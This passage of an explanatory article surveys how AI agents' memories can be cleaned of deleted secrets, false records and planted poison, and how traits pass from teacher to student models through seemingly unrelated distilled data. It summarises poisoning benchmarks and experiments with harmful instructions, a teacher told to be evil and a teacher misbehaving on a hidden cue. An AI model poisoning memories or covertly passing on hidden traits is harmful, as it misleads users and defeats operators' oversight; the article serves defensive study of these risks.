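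A tester can guard against this by saving the raw replies and searching them for the secret. Running the test on an agent that still has its record would also help. If that agent scores zero as well, the fault is in the test. *AfterDeleteBench* has no such agent, so its results can't show what share of the normally available information a deletion removes.

Testing with codes also limits the results, because a code is either exactly right or wrong, whereas an agent can reveal a diagnosis or a shop policy in many wordings. The three models have about 7 to 14 billion weights, and the researchers used a simple memory that they fully controlled. The percentages may be quite different in a commercial assistant.

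### What the surrounding records give away

Even an agent with no summaries may be able to work out a deleted secret. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into 15 fictional conversations. The conversations average 2,893 messages, and each covers one to three months of work, family and social life. For each secret, they marked the messages that state it and about eight others that support it without stating it.

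In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's chief financial officer. Other messages still show that the company hired the firm, who owns it, who the owner's spouse is, and what job the spouse has. Two messages support each of these four links, so the fact can be inferred from 2⁴ = 16 different combinations of messages. Deleting both messages for any one link would eliminate all 16.

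In general, let D be the messages that state the secret, and let each set S be a smallest combination of other messages that implies it. A deletion X succeeds if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

X must include everything in D and at least one message from every combination. Three supporting messages are enough on average, and five are always enough.

Zhang and colleagues then measured recovery in two ways. *Native recovery* is how often the agent answers correctly using its own search. *Residual recovery* is how often the same model answers correctly when given all the surviving entries that came from the marked messages. The questions were multiple-choice with an option to decline, and a secret counted as recovered only if the model chose correctly in both orderings of the options. The model that Zhang and colleagues used to check the questions got none right without any memory.

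These are the results for the simplest store, which keeps every message word for word, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. The last column is the share of residual recovery that the agent's own answers don't reveal, calculated as (residual − native) ÷ residual.

| Messages deleted | Native | Residual | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5% |
| Those stating the secret | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39% |
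| Also the ten closest to the request | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62% |
| Instead, ten that the model picks from the closest 20 | 10.3% | 44.3% | 77% |

Across five memory designs and four models, residual recovery after the last kind of deletion ranged from 39% to 76%. As the deletions went on, the agent's answers became a less reliable guide to what remained in memory. The same search program proposes messages for deletion and finds messages for later answers, so it tends to miss the same evidence both times. A user who tested the deletion by asking the assistant could therefore wrongly conclude that the evidence was gone.

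Ten deletions were enough in principle, but the search program often failed to find the right messages. In the hired-firm case, the supporting messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity to the request. The top 20 included only two of them, from different links. The model deleted both, but every link still had at least one supporting message. With 50 candidates, the model found and deleted both messages for one link, and the secret could no longer be recovered.

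A larger trial on 144 of the secrets had similar results. Deleting all 20 candidates still left residual recovery at 43% to 72%, depending on the system. Choosing ten from 60 candidates instead of 20 lowered residual recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points. Chains of relationships like the one in the hired-firm case were the hardest to break, because their messages name the right people without using the words of the request.

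Residual recovery is a demanding measure because the reader gets the relevant entries in one bundle, while a curious colleague would have to find them among thousands. It measures what the store can still support, which matters most if someone copies the store or the operator installs a better search program.

Most of the evidence in this benchmark also didn't come from the deleted message. An agent that had never received that message could work out the secret from the same records, so by *AfterDeleteBench*'s standard there would be nothing left to remove. *MEMCUT* applies a stricter standard, which suits a user who wants the assistant not to know something at all. Meeting that standard may mean deleting a contract or an appointment that the user still needs.

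### Losing the trail

Software can delete or rebuild derived state only if it has a record of which entries came from which. Summarising often destroys this record. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can do well on tests of recall while dropping its sources, and that no later step can recover them.

Suppose the shop's agent condenses 30 notes into a paragraph that includes the sentence "Most customers with broken items are happy with express delivery." Monday's note contributed to that sentence, but a search for the note's wording won't find it. If the other 29 notes support the sentence, it should stay, but someone who finds it can't tell whether they do. Asking the agent for its source won't resolve this, because the model has only the paragraph.

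The agent's software therefore has to record the sources when it writes the summary. Even then, it can usually record only which notes the summarising model was given, which may be all 30, and not which ones the model used. Treating every note it was given as a source is safer but marks more harmless memories for deletion.

Many systems don't delete memories. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 deal with retrieving memories and 66 with forgetting them. Forgetting usually means lowering an old entry's rank in searches, so the system can still retrieve it when given the right question.

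The order of the work matters as well. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues advise operators to isolate a bad record and save its links to other entries before deleting it, because the deletion may erase the only evidence of where it went. They also explain why a report of complete removal means less than it seems to. An operator can only calculate

completeness = descendants repaired ÷ descendants found

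If Monday's note has 20 descendants and staff find and repair only eight, completeness is still 100% because it counts only the descendants they found, but the other 12 remain in use. Chen and colleagues therefore want a deletion report to list the stores that staff checked, the descendants they found, the tests they ran, anything they couldn't reach and any traces that remained. The reader then knows what the search covered, though the report can't identify the 12 descendants that staff missed.

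### Errors that the agent copies by itself

The number of descendants can grow quickly, even without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a store that an agent both reads and writes. They invented a company and a figure for it, then filled the store with ten records of the figure, nine of which had one digit wrong. In each round, the software drew eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store, without ever removing any records.

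After 150 rounds, the store was mostly false in 173 of 220 runs with five models, mostly true in 39 and in between in eight. In each of two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the eight records in the first draw were false. The model answered with the true figure in one run, where the store ended up 7% false, and with the false figure in the other, where it ended up 99.4% false.

By then, the second store held one true record, the nine false ones from the start and 150 wrong answers that the model had added. Deleting all nine originals would still have left the store 99.3% false. The experimenters planted those nine, but the model's 150 were ordinary errors based on what it had read, so a filter for malicious text would have found nothing. Labelling the records by source didn't help either, unless the label happened to correlate with truth. Source labels can help staff find records derived from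 the originals, but they don't show the model which records are true.

Early correction worked better than late correction. In a small comparison of 15 runs per schedule, 47% of stores ended up with mostly false records when nobody intervened. Adding 15 true records at the start reduced this to 20%, while adding them at the end reduced it only to 40%. The ranking was the same in a larger set of runs.

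These results depend partly on the experiment's setup. The models couldn't have known the invented figure from their training. With real facts, when all the retrieved records were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. When Chen and colleagues replaced the random draw with a search by similarity, the share of stores that ended mostly false changed by 50 percentage points in one setting and by only 7 in another. A true record always survived somewhere in the experiment's store, but many agents overwrite or merge old notes instead of keeping them all, and overwriting can erase the last true record.

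## Can an agent's memory be repaired without wiping it?

Suppose the shop learns on Friday that Monday's note about express replacements was false. By then the agent has a summary, a plan and a procedure that all draw on the note. The shop has four options, none of which can bring back parcels already sent.

| Option | What happens to the false rule | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the note | It may survive in the summary, plan and procedure | Almost nothing |
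| Restore Sunday's saved memory | It disappears from memory | Everything the agent has learned since Sunday |
| Wipe the memory | It disappears from memory | Everything the agent has ever saved |
| Trace the note's effects and repair them | It disappears wherever the software can trace it | Records that the software can't rebuild, and the cost of rebuilding the others |

Deleting the source is sometimes enough. For *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, researchers deleted the records responsible for agents' poisoned answers, then had the agents search and answer again. More than 90% of the new answers were clean. The shop could reasonably try this first, but it would still have to ask the agent other questions, because the summary or the procedure might affect those answers.

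In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar compared the broader options in a small simulation. An agent read a malicious file in one session and picked up harmless facts in the next. The repair software then learned which file was malicious. Later sessions tested whether the attack still worked and whether the agent remembered the harmless facts.

Wiping the memory stopped the attack but lost all the facts. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying everything after it also stopped the attack and kept 75% of the facts, with 17 model calls after detection. Selective replay withdrew only the records derived from the malicious file and repeated only the steps that had written them. It did equally well with nine calls. An agent with no repair used eight calls in the later sessions, so selective replay added about one call and full replay added nine.

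This advantage depended on how the agent stored its memories. When it kept one running summary instead of separate records, the software could never safely repeat only the affected steps, so it always restored the checkpoint. Uyar also ran selective replay six times with a real model of 14 billion weights, on two tasks with separate records. All six runs stopped the attack and preserved the harmless fact.

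### Following a false record

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to trace a false record through both an agent's memory and its actions. In one example, a customer-support agent has a summary that correctly gives a refund window of 30 days. While updating the summary, the agent mistakenly changes the window to 45 days. A customer later asks about the refund window and gets the wrong answer.

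The method assumes that somebody has already identified the false summary. It also needs *provenance*, a record of which sources each stored item came from. The repair then has five steps:

1. Build a graph. Every memory, claim, plan, tool call and answer becomes a point, with an arrow to each later item that used it. The software takes these arrows from identifiers that the agent logged as it worked.
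2. Trace what the false record reached. Starting from the faulty update, the software follows the arrows forward to 21 items: five memories, four memory reads, four claims, four answers and four steps that wrote or updated memories. It ignores items that merely came later.
3. Spare whatever has independent support. Four of the five memories also rest on sources that the error didn't affect, so they stay. The later claims and answers have no such support.
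4. Set aside the rest. The software deletes the false summary and marks the unsupported claims and answers as invalid, so that no later step can use them. If an unsupported memory still contained the false figure, the software would quarantine it, which means keeping it for inspection but hiding it from the agent.
5. Replay only what the answer needs. The agent repeats the faulty update and the steps that lead to the customer's answer. The new summary and the new answer both say 30 days.

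The replay may have to include calls to outside tools. In a shopping example, a false memory gave one store's price as $88.67 when it was really $63.99, so the agent recommended another store at $66.95. Deleting the false price didn't correct the comparison the agent had already made. The agent had to run the comparison again, and none of the other methods Wang and colleagues tested got this case right. Repeating a price check is harmless, but a replay that includes an order needs the same protection against duplicates as a rollback.

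### Correct now, or correct next time too

Wang and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted one to three false memories in each case and told the repair software which ones were false. The strongest competing method used a language model to read the failed run and decide what to delete and what to repeat.

They checked each repair twice. First they looked at whether the agent now gave the right answer. If it did, they loaded only the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. *Recurrence* is the share of these second answers that were wrong. Multiplying the first success rate by the second gives a rough figure for repairs that lasted:

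lasting repairs ≈ recovery × (1 − recurrence)

| Repair | Recovery | Recurrence | Lasting repairs | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Language-model judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided, with full replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |
| Wiping the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |

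Dependency-guided repair gave the most correct answers immediately after the repair and used far fewer calls than the language-model judge. But the judge's repairs lasted more often, and repairs made by replaying every step that could be replayed lasted even more often, though they used about four times the resources of dependency-guided repair.

Most of the recurrence came from *stale* memories, which should have been replaced but weren't. Say a traveller switches from economy to business class, but the agent fails to save the new preference and the old one stays in memory. A narrow repair removes the old preference, and the agent then answers correctly because it can still find the new one in the conversation. But a fresh agent has only the repaired memory, which may contain no preference. This probably explains why 94.1% of stale cases recovered at first, but 78.1% of those then failed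 the second check. Memories that the researchers had corrupted outright never caused a recurrence once the first answer was right.

The comparison with the judge may not hold for other models. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, recurrence was 9.1% for dependency-guided repair and 10.8% for the judge. With Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6.1% and 19.6%. Recovery was nearly equal on Gemini and somewhat higher for dependency-guided repair on Qwen. Each figure comes from a single run. The comparison between narrow and full replay is better evidence that narrowness causes recurrence, because those two versions differ only in how much they replay. However, the researchers ran that comparison only on GPT-4o.

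The shop could use the narrow repair while a customer is waiting and run the full replay overnight. After either one, it should ask the question again in a fresh session, since the first correct answer may have come from the conversation rather than the repaired memory.

### When one good source saves a bad record

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in step 3. It keeps a claim or plan that cites at least one sound source, even if that source supports only part of it. For example, if a plan set both a destination and a budget, and a sound source supported only the destination, the software would keep the whole plan, even though the budget might have come from the false memory.

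The test for stored memories is also lenient. The software keeps a memory if it can trace it back to any trustworthy starting point, including a message from the user, and nearly everything an agent saves goes back to some message. Of the 143 derived memories that the software examined in the 150 cases, 141 passed, and it quarantined none. It kept every harmless memory, but it removed hardly anything except records already known to be false, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would separate good derived memories from bad ones.

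The shop's summary would also pass. It condenses 30 notes, 29 of them sound, and any one of the sound notes would be enough to keep the whole summary, including the false rule. A stricter test could require support for each statement in a record, but the agent would then have to log which source supports each one.

In these cases, the support check mainly reduced the number of model calls. Without it, the software needed 6.5 calls instead of 5.7 and kept 98.6% of harmless memories instead of all of them. Recovery rose slightly, to 88.0%, and recurrence stayed at about 26.5%.

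### Withdrawing the records first

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, start from the opposite assumption. Their software immediately withdraws every record derived from the bad one and returns a record to service only after rebuilding and testing it. The shop's summary, plan and procedure would all become unavailable together. The software would write a new summary from the other 29 notes, test it, and then use it to build a new procedure.

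Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth. The software therefore chooses the set of records that gives the highest total of

value − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. It can choose a record only if it also chooses every other rebuilt record that this one needs. To take some invented numbers, let the summary have a value of 2 and a cost of 10, and the procedure a value of 5 and a cost of 4. With λ at 0.3, the summary scores −1 and the procedure 3.8. The summary isn't worth rebuilding for its own sake, but the procedure needs it and the two together score 2.8, so the software rebuilds both. A standard algorithm for networks finds the best set exactly. A simpler rule, which picked records by their value for money, recovered less and cost more in all six of the researchers' comparisons.

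The experiments used records from two benchmarks, one of tool use and one of long-term memory. The researchers deleted or corrected a source, or changed an outside tool that the records relied on. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records in service, while MemoRepair left none. MemoRepair's design ensures this result when provenance is complete, but withdrawing everything without repairing anything also achieves it.

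MemoRepair restored 91.1% to 94.3% as many records as an exhaustive repair did, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even the exhaustive repair often restored few. After a deletion in the long-term memory benchmark, it restored 5.5% of the records considered for repair, and MemoRepair restored 5.1%. After a correction, the figures were 35.6% and 33.1%, because the software had a replacement source to build from. For deletions, MemoRepair can therefore come close to wiping everything derived from the deleted record, although it leaves unrelated memories alone.

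It also matters how a record is tested before it returns to service. A check of the record's format alone passed 88.6% of faulty replacements, and a check of task performance alone passed 29.8%, while only the full set of checks caught them all.

The guarantee also weakens quickly when provenance is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues deleted some of the recorded links at random and measured how many affected records stayed in service:

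| Links missing | Affected records still in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

A missing link can hide everything that lies beyond it. If the software can reach a record only through a chain of 19 links, and each has a 1% chance of being missing, the chance of losing the record is

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%

With 5% of links missing, the same chain gives 62%. Both figures are close to the measured ones, so the damage is about what we expect from long chains. An agent whose summaries feed further summaries needs better records than one that mostly keeps separate notes.

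Repairing the written memory also does little to remove a lesson that has reached the weights. In one experiment that included a skill stored in an adapter, memory repair alone stopped the agent from using outdated records but suppressed only 12.5% of the unwanted material in the adapter, compared with 8.7% before any repair. Unlearning alone suppressed 85.7% of that material, but 83.4% of the agent's actions still relied on outdated information. Only combining the two methods addressed both problems.

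### Removing the poison and keeping the rest

An operator without such tools may ask the agent to clean up its own memory. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested this in 310 cases. They planted a harmful instruction during an ordinary task, then gave each poisoned agent the same neutral request, which didn't say what to remove. They repeated the cases with 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model.

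On average, 86.3% of the poisoned cases passed the check that the harmful instruction was gone or harmless. But only 62.5% passed the check that every required harmless memory had survived, and 56.1% passed both. The failures divide up as follows:

| Result | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Poison removed, harmless memories kept | 56.1% |
| Poison removed, harmless memories lost | 30.2% |
| Poison left, harmless memories kept | 6.4% |
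| Poison left, harmless memories lost | 7.3% |

An operator who checked only for the poison would have missed the damage in more than a third of the apparent successes. A repair fails the second check if it loses even one required memory. A language model judged both checks. It agreed with each of two human annotators on about 91% of a sample of labels from the benchmark, so the percentages could be several points off.

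Results depended heavily on the agent program. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and model (GPT-5.5), the OpenClaw agent passed both checks in 93.3% of cases, while the Hermes agent passed both in 24.0%. A good result for a memory system in one agent therefore may not carry over to another.

PurgeBench, a benchmark that Munirathinam (2026) describes in *memorywire*, combines removal and preservation in a single score:

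score = (2 × E × U ÷ (E + U)) × R

E is how much of the poison the repair eradicates, U is how much of the memory's usefulness remains, and R is how well the repair resists the poison's return. All three run from 0 to 1. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of E and U, which is low if either of them is low. A repair with E at 0.9, U at 0.6 and R at 0.9 gets

(2 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 1.5) × 0.9 = 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65

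Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because U is zero. If the score used an ordinary average of E and U, a complete wipe would get 0.5 before the multiplication by R. Since the result is multiplied by R, a perfect clean-up also scores zero if all of the poison comes back.

Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and tried seven repair procedures. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. A program that searches for leaked secrets and the typical wording of attacks scored only 0.036, because the planted entries read like plausible facts. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the winning tool, and acknowledges that nobody else has checked the results.

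Every automatic procedure that didn't wipe the memory store failed when a harmful instruction was inside a true memory from a trusted source. In the shop, this might be a staff note that says, "Mr Okafor is deaf, so email him, and refund him without asking for photographs." Deleting the note would lose the advice about email, and keeping it would leave the refund instruction in place. A filter by source lets the note through because a member of staff wrote it, and a filter by content is likely to miss it because the sentence looks ordinary.

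Munirathinam's tool can quarantine notes like this for a person to review. He also suggests cutting out only the harmful words, but hasn't built this yet. Filtering by source might not help with the shop's original problem either, because the shop's own agent wrote the false rule. The filter would have to keep the rule or delete everything the agent had written.

### When false memories support one another

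Most of these repairs start from a known bad record. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, try to find the record after an agent has done something harmful. Their program removes one memory at a time and runs the same request again:

influence = harm in the original answer − harm without this memory

It also measures how strongly each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It puts the two measures on a common scale, adds them with weights of 0.6 for influence and 0.4 for contradiction, and deletes the memories with the highest totals.

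In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 70% of the time before the audit. After it, none succeeded if false memories made up 20% of the store or less, but 60% succeeded when the share was 25%, and 90% when it was 50%. In a shopping task, the audit began to fail when the share was somewhere between 15% and 24%.

Both measures fail when more than one note contains the same error. Suppose two notes each contain the false rule about express replacements. If the program removes either one, the agent still finds the rule in the other, so both notes get an influence of zero. The notes also agree with each other, which makes them look less out of place. In a store like the one that filled up with false company figures, the single true record would contradict the rest, and an audit like this might delete it.

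Even with few false memories, the perfect results depend on the choice of weights. When Tan and colleagues gave influence a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, about 30% of attacks on the question-answering agent still succeeded. An operator wouldn't know the best weight in advance. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, an adapted version of the audit removed only 31% of the false memories, even though it had information that the other methods didn't get.

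Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or cleaning up the whole memory store once false memories reinforce one another. The shop can't directly tell whether its agent's memory has reached that point, because it doesn't know how many records are false. But if staff remove the most suspect records one at a time and the agent keeps giving the same wrong answer, several records probably support it. The shop could then try removing them in groups. If that fails too, it can restore a copy of the memory saved before the first false record and add back only the later records that staff have checked.

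## Does the removed material live on in models trained on the system's outputs?

Repairing the shop's agent does not change anything outside the agent. Suppose that before anyone noticed the false rule about express replacements, the shop had used 20,000 practice conversations written by the agent's model to train a smaller model for its web chat. The chat model has its own weights, so repairing the agent on Friday would not change it.

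A contaminated model can affect another model's training in three ways. It can write the text that the other model trains on, which is called distillation. It can label data, for instance by choosing the better of two answers. It can also score the other model's answers during reinforcement learning. Distilling a model into a new student model after the removal can make the removal last longer, but distilling it before the removal copies the fault into the student.

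If the conversations state the rule, staff can at least search for it. Some traits pass through text that never mentions them.

### Traits in unrelated data

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher receives an instruction saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything except numbers and separators. The student trains on what is left, without the instruction, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often.

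Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and they had a mathematical argument for why shared weights matter. In simplified form, let the student start at weights w₀ and the teacher be at w₀ + Δ, where Δ is small and includes the trait. On any text, their outputs differ by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the output. A training step that shrinks the squared difference is

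step = η(g·Δ)g

and its product with Δ, which shows whether the step points towards the teacher, is

step·Δ = η(g·Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, their gradients differ and the argument fails.

That left open whether transfer fails too. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using families of small open models whose members differ in known ways, mainly Pythia models with 160 million weights. They gave each teacher model a favourite animal, had it write number lists and trained student models on them. They trained control students on lists from the same base model without the preference. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

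| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These shares would rarely exceed 5% by chance, so shared starting weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. The typical effect between unrelated models is small, though the largest gain when both weights and data order differed was 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

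Transfer was weak when both models came from early in their original training, even though the early teachers had learned the preference almost perfectly, but it rose sharply for models from later in training. Models developed the ability to pass on a preference separately from the ability to pick one up, and swapping teacher and student could change the result a lot. In a second set of experiments, students copied the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but picked up little from any of them. An operator therefore can't conclude that a contaminated model won't influence other models just because it fails to influence a copy of itself.

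Nief and colleagues think the whole effect is fragile. In their experiments it depended on the width of the adapter used for fine-tuning, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, so the title of Nief's paper is too strong. But the paper's finding about prompts matters for testing. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, so a tester who left out the prompt would have seen almost no effect.

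### Exam knowledge and risky choices

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model's exam knowledge passes to student models trained on its other outputs. They trained teachers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and then trained students on either 3,000 of a teacher's number lists or its answers to 3,000 general questions. After training on the general answers, one student, Gemma-4B, rose from 29.29% to 35.86% on GPQA.

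Those percentages fit a test of 198 questions, with 58 right before and 71 after. The gain of 6.6 points is 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is about 4.7 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about 16. A question-by-question comparison could be more sensitive, but it would reach significance only if no more than about 40 answers had switched between right and wrong. This was the largest GPQA gain in the study. The same student gained two points, or four questions, from number lists alone.

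A control on another student, Qwen3-0.6B, is more informative. Number lists from a teacher trained on GPQA raised its score by 3.5 points, but lists from a clean teacher raised it by 2.0, so more than half of the gain did not come from training the teacher on the exam. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the student scored 56.3% with the exam-trained teacher and 47.4% with the clean one. The scores are consistent with a test of 1,172 questions, which would make the difference more than four standard errors. Most of the experiments used a single training run, so random variation in training could still account for some of the difference.

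The ARC teacher had trained only on practice questions, not on the test, so the student probably learned skill from it rather than a list of answers. If the competitor in the earlier example can demand the removal of a general improvement in mathematics, it can arguably demand that the improvement be removed from the students as well.

Some behaviours pass to students less easily. When a teacher misbehaved only in response to a hidden cue, students trained on its written output picked up almost none of this behaviour, probably because the output showed no sign of it. Students trained to copy the teacher's full probabilities sometimes picked up a great deal of it.

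*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) came closest to ordinary commercial distillation. Tang and Yen made two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal. Both versions answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. They then trained students from other model families on the correct answers. In test scenarios, a Granite student avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after learning from the more cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other. The same student showed little difference with a Mistral teacher.

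Further training repaired the behaviour better than it removed the influence. Tang and Yen used preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers:

| Student | Teacher | Harm avoided before | Harm avoided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Ordinary | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Ordinary | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |

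The repaired Granite student avoids harm far more often than an untreated student of the ordinary teacher, which may be enough for an operator who cares only about conduct. However, when the ordinary teacher's student gets the same treatment, it scores seven points higher than the repaired student, so some of the repaired student's own teacher's influence remains. In Qwen2.5, the treatment hardly narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning on examples from the same safety dataset made all four students much worse, and they then avoided harm less than 8% of the time.

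### Why filtering the text may not help

These datasets may contain no unwanted content for a filter to find. Tang and Yen found that their two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often at common words such as "how" and "rather". Banning these words wouldn't work, because the teachers differed at only 35% of the appearances of "how" in one teacher's answers. Training without the positions where the teachers differed reduced the gap between students by 29% in Qwen2.5 and 59% in Granite, while leaving out random positions didn't reduce it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) similarly found that five tokens per sequence carried about 70% of the measured signal.

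Finding these positions requires comparing the teacher with a clean version of it. An operator who has just completed a rollback has one, so this is a plausible remedy, though only a partial one. Paraphrasing the answers doesn't fully remove the teacher's influence either. Tang and Yen had three other models paraphrase them, and the students still differed depending on the original teacher in all nine combinations they tried.

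Sometimes the order of the numbers hardly matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo.

Small trials can also miss a trait that students inherit. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, told a teacher model to be evil and trained student models on lists of numbers it generated. The students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, against 2.0% for a control. With little data, a student could also show a different trait from its teacher's. A teacher fond of tigers produced a student fond of lions, so testing for a fondness for tigers on a pilot dataset would have found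 little.

### Labels, scores and inherited weights

A model can pass on a trait by judging another model's outputs, even if it writes none of the training text itself. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write number lists and a judge model with a favourite animal pick the best and worst of each batch. Training on these choices moved the student towards the judge's animal, and swapping the "best" and "worst" labels moved it away. The effect was uneven, and weakest for pandas. The student and judge were copies of the same model.

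A model passes less on to a student through scores than through text it writes. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, and established transfer in 17. Even in those 17, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by only about 2% to 18% between students with opposing judges, and the animal a student named rarely changed. The study detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. A contaminated judge from another family is therefore a lower priority than a contaminated model that wrote the training text, though the experiments used students with fewer than two billion weights.

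A reward model, which scores answers during training, usually starts as an ordinary language model, so it may itself be built on the withdrawn model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Google's Gemma rank words about relationships higher than those built on Meta's Llama, which favour words about achievement and freedom. When they trained both kinds on identical data, the gap narrowed, but it took roughly 100,000 human preferences to mostly disappear. A gap between Qwen and the other two remained at that point. These are broad leanings rather than specific removed material, but they are a reason to check any reward model built on a withdrawn model, even if it never trained on that model's outputs.

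Other fine-tuned versions of a withdrawn model have the same problem more directly, because they start from its weights. So do merged models. If one model has the bad update Δ₁, another has a useful update Δ₂, and an engineer averages them, then

merged weights = w₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

The result contains half of the bad update, although the bad behaviour might shrink by more or less than half. Dong and colleagues combined pairs of adapters that favoured different plants, and the plant the combination favoured depended on the proportions. None of these experiments cleaned a base model and then checked the merges and fine-tuned versions people had already made from it, so an operator has to test each of those.

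### Listing and testing the successors

The shop's list would include the chat model, an email sorter trained on the agent's labels, any model whose replies the agent scored, and everything built from the agent's weights. It would also include any model trained on the outputs of those models.

Each successor needs a twin. The shop takes the restored model, gives it the prompts that the contaminated one answered, applies the same filters and trains a second student from the same starting weights with the same settings. For any probe,

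inherited effect = successor's score − twin's score

The test should compare the chat model with the twin as well as with itself before training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat model gave the false rule to 4 customers in 100 before training and gives it to 18 afterward. If the twin gives it to 15, most of the rise came from learning to sound like a helpful shop. The probes should use the system prompt from training as well as the one in service. Nief and colleagues found that random variation in generating the data mattered much more than random variation in training on it, so several twins, each trained on freshly generated data, are better than one.

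The twin can also replace the old model. If the model is small, the shop may as well train a twin, put it into service and retire the old model without measuring how bad it was. Tang and Yen found that swapping in the ordinary teacher's answers made students more cautious with no significant loss of accuracy. For an expensive successor, a smaller twin can reveal a problem but, given Dong and colleagues' results, can't rule one out. Retiring the model makes sense if nobody can reconstruct its training data, or if somebody has a right to the removal and the model isn't worth rebuilding. If only the model's behavior matters, further training may be enough.

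All this depends on keeping records from the start. For each generated dataset, the records should give the exact version of the model that wrote or labelled it, that model's system prompt and settings, the prompts it answered and the filters applied. For each training run, they should list the starting weights, the datasets and any judge. Staff can then trace a bad model's successors, much as repair software traces a false memory. Dong and colleagues also call for tracking the source of generated data. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) proposes that every distilled model come with a statement of which of its teacher's abilities it has lost. The same document could name the teacher and list what the student may have picked up, including memorised private data, which Wang notes can also pass to students.

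Records cover only the models the shop knows about. If it published the 20,000 conversations or sold access to the contaminated agent, other people may have trained on the outputs, and the shop can only tell them which dates and versions to avoid.
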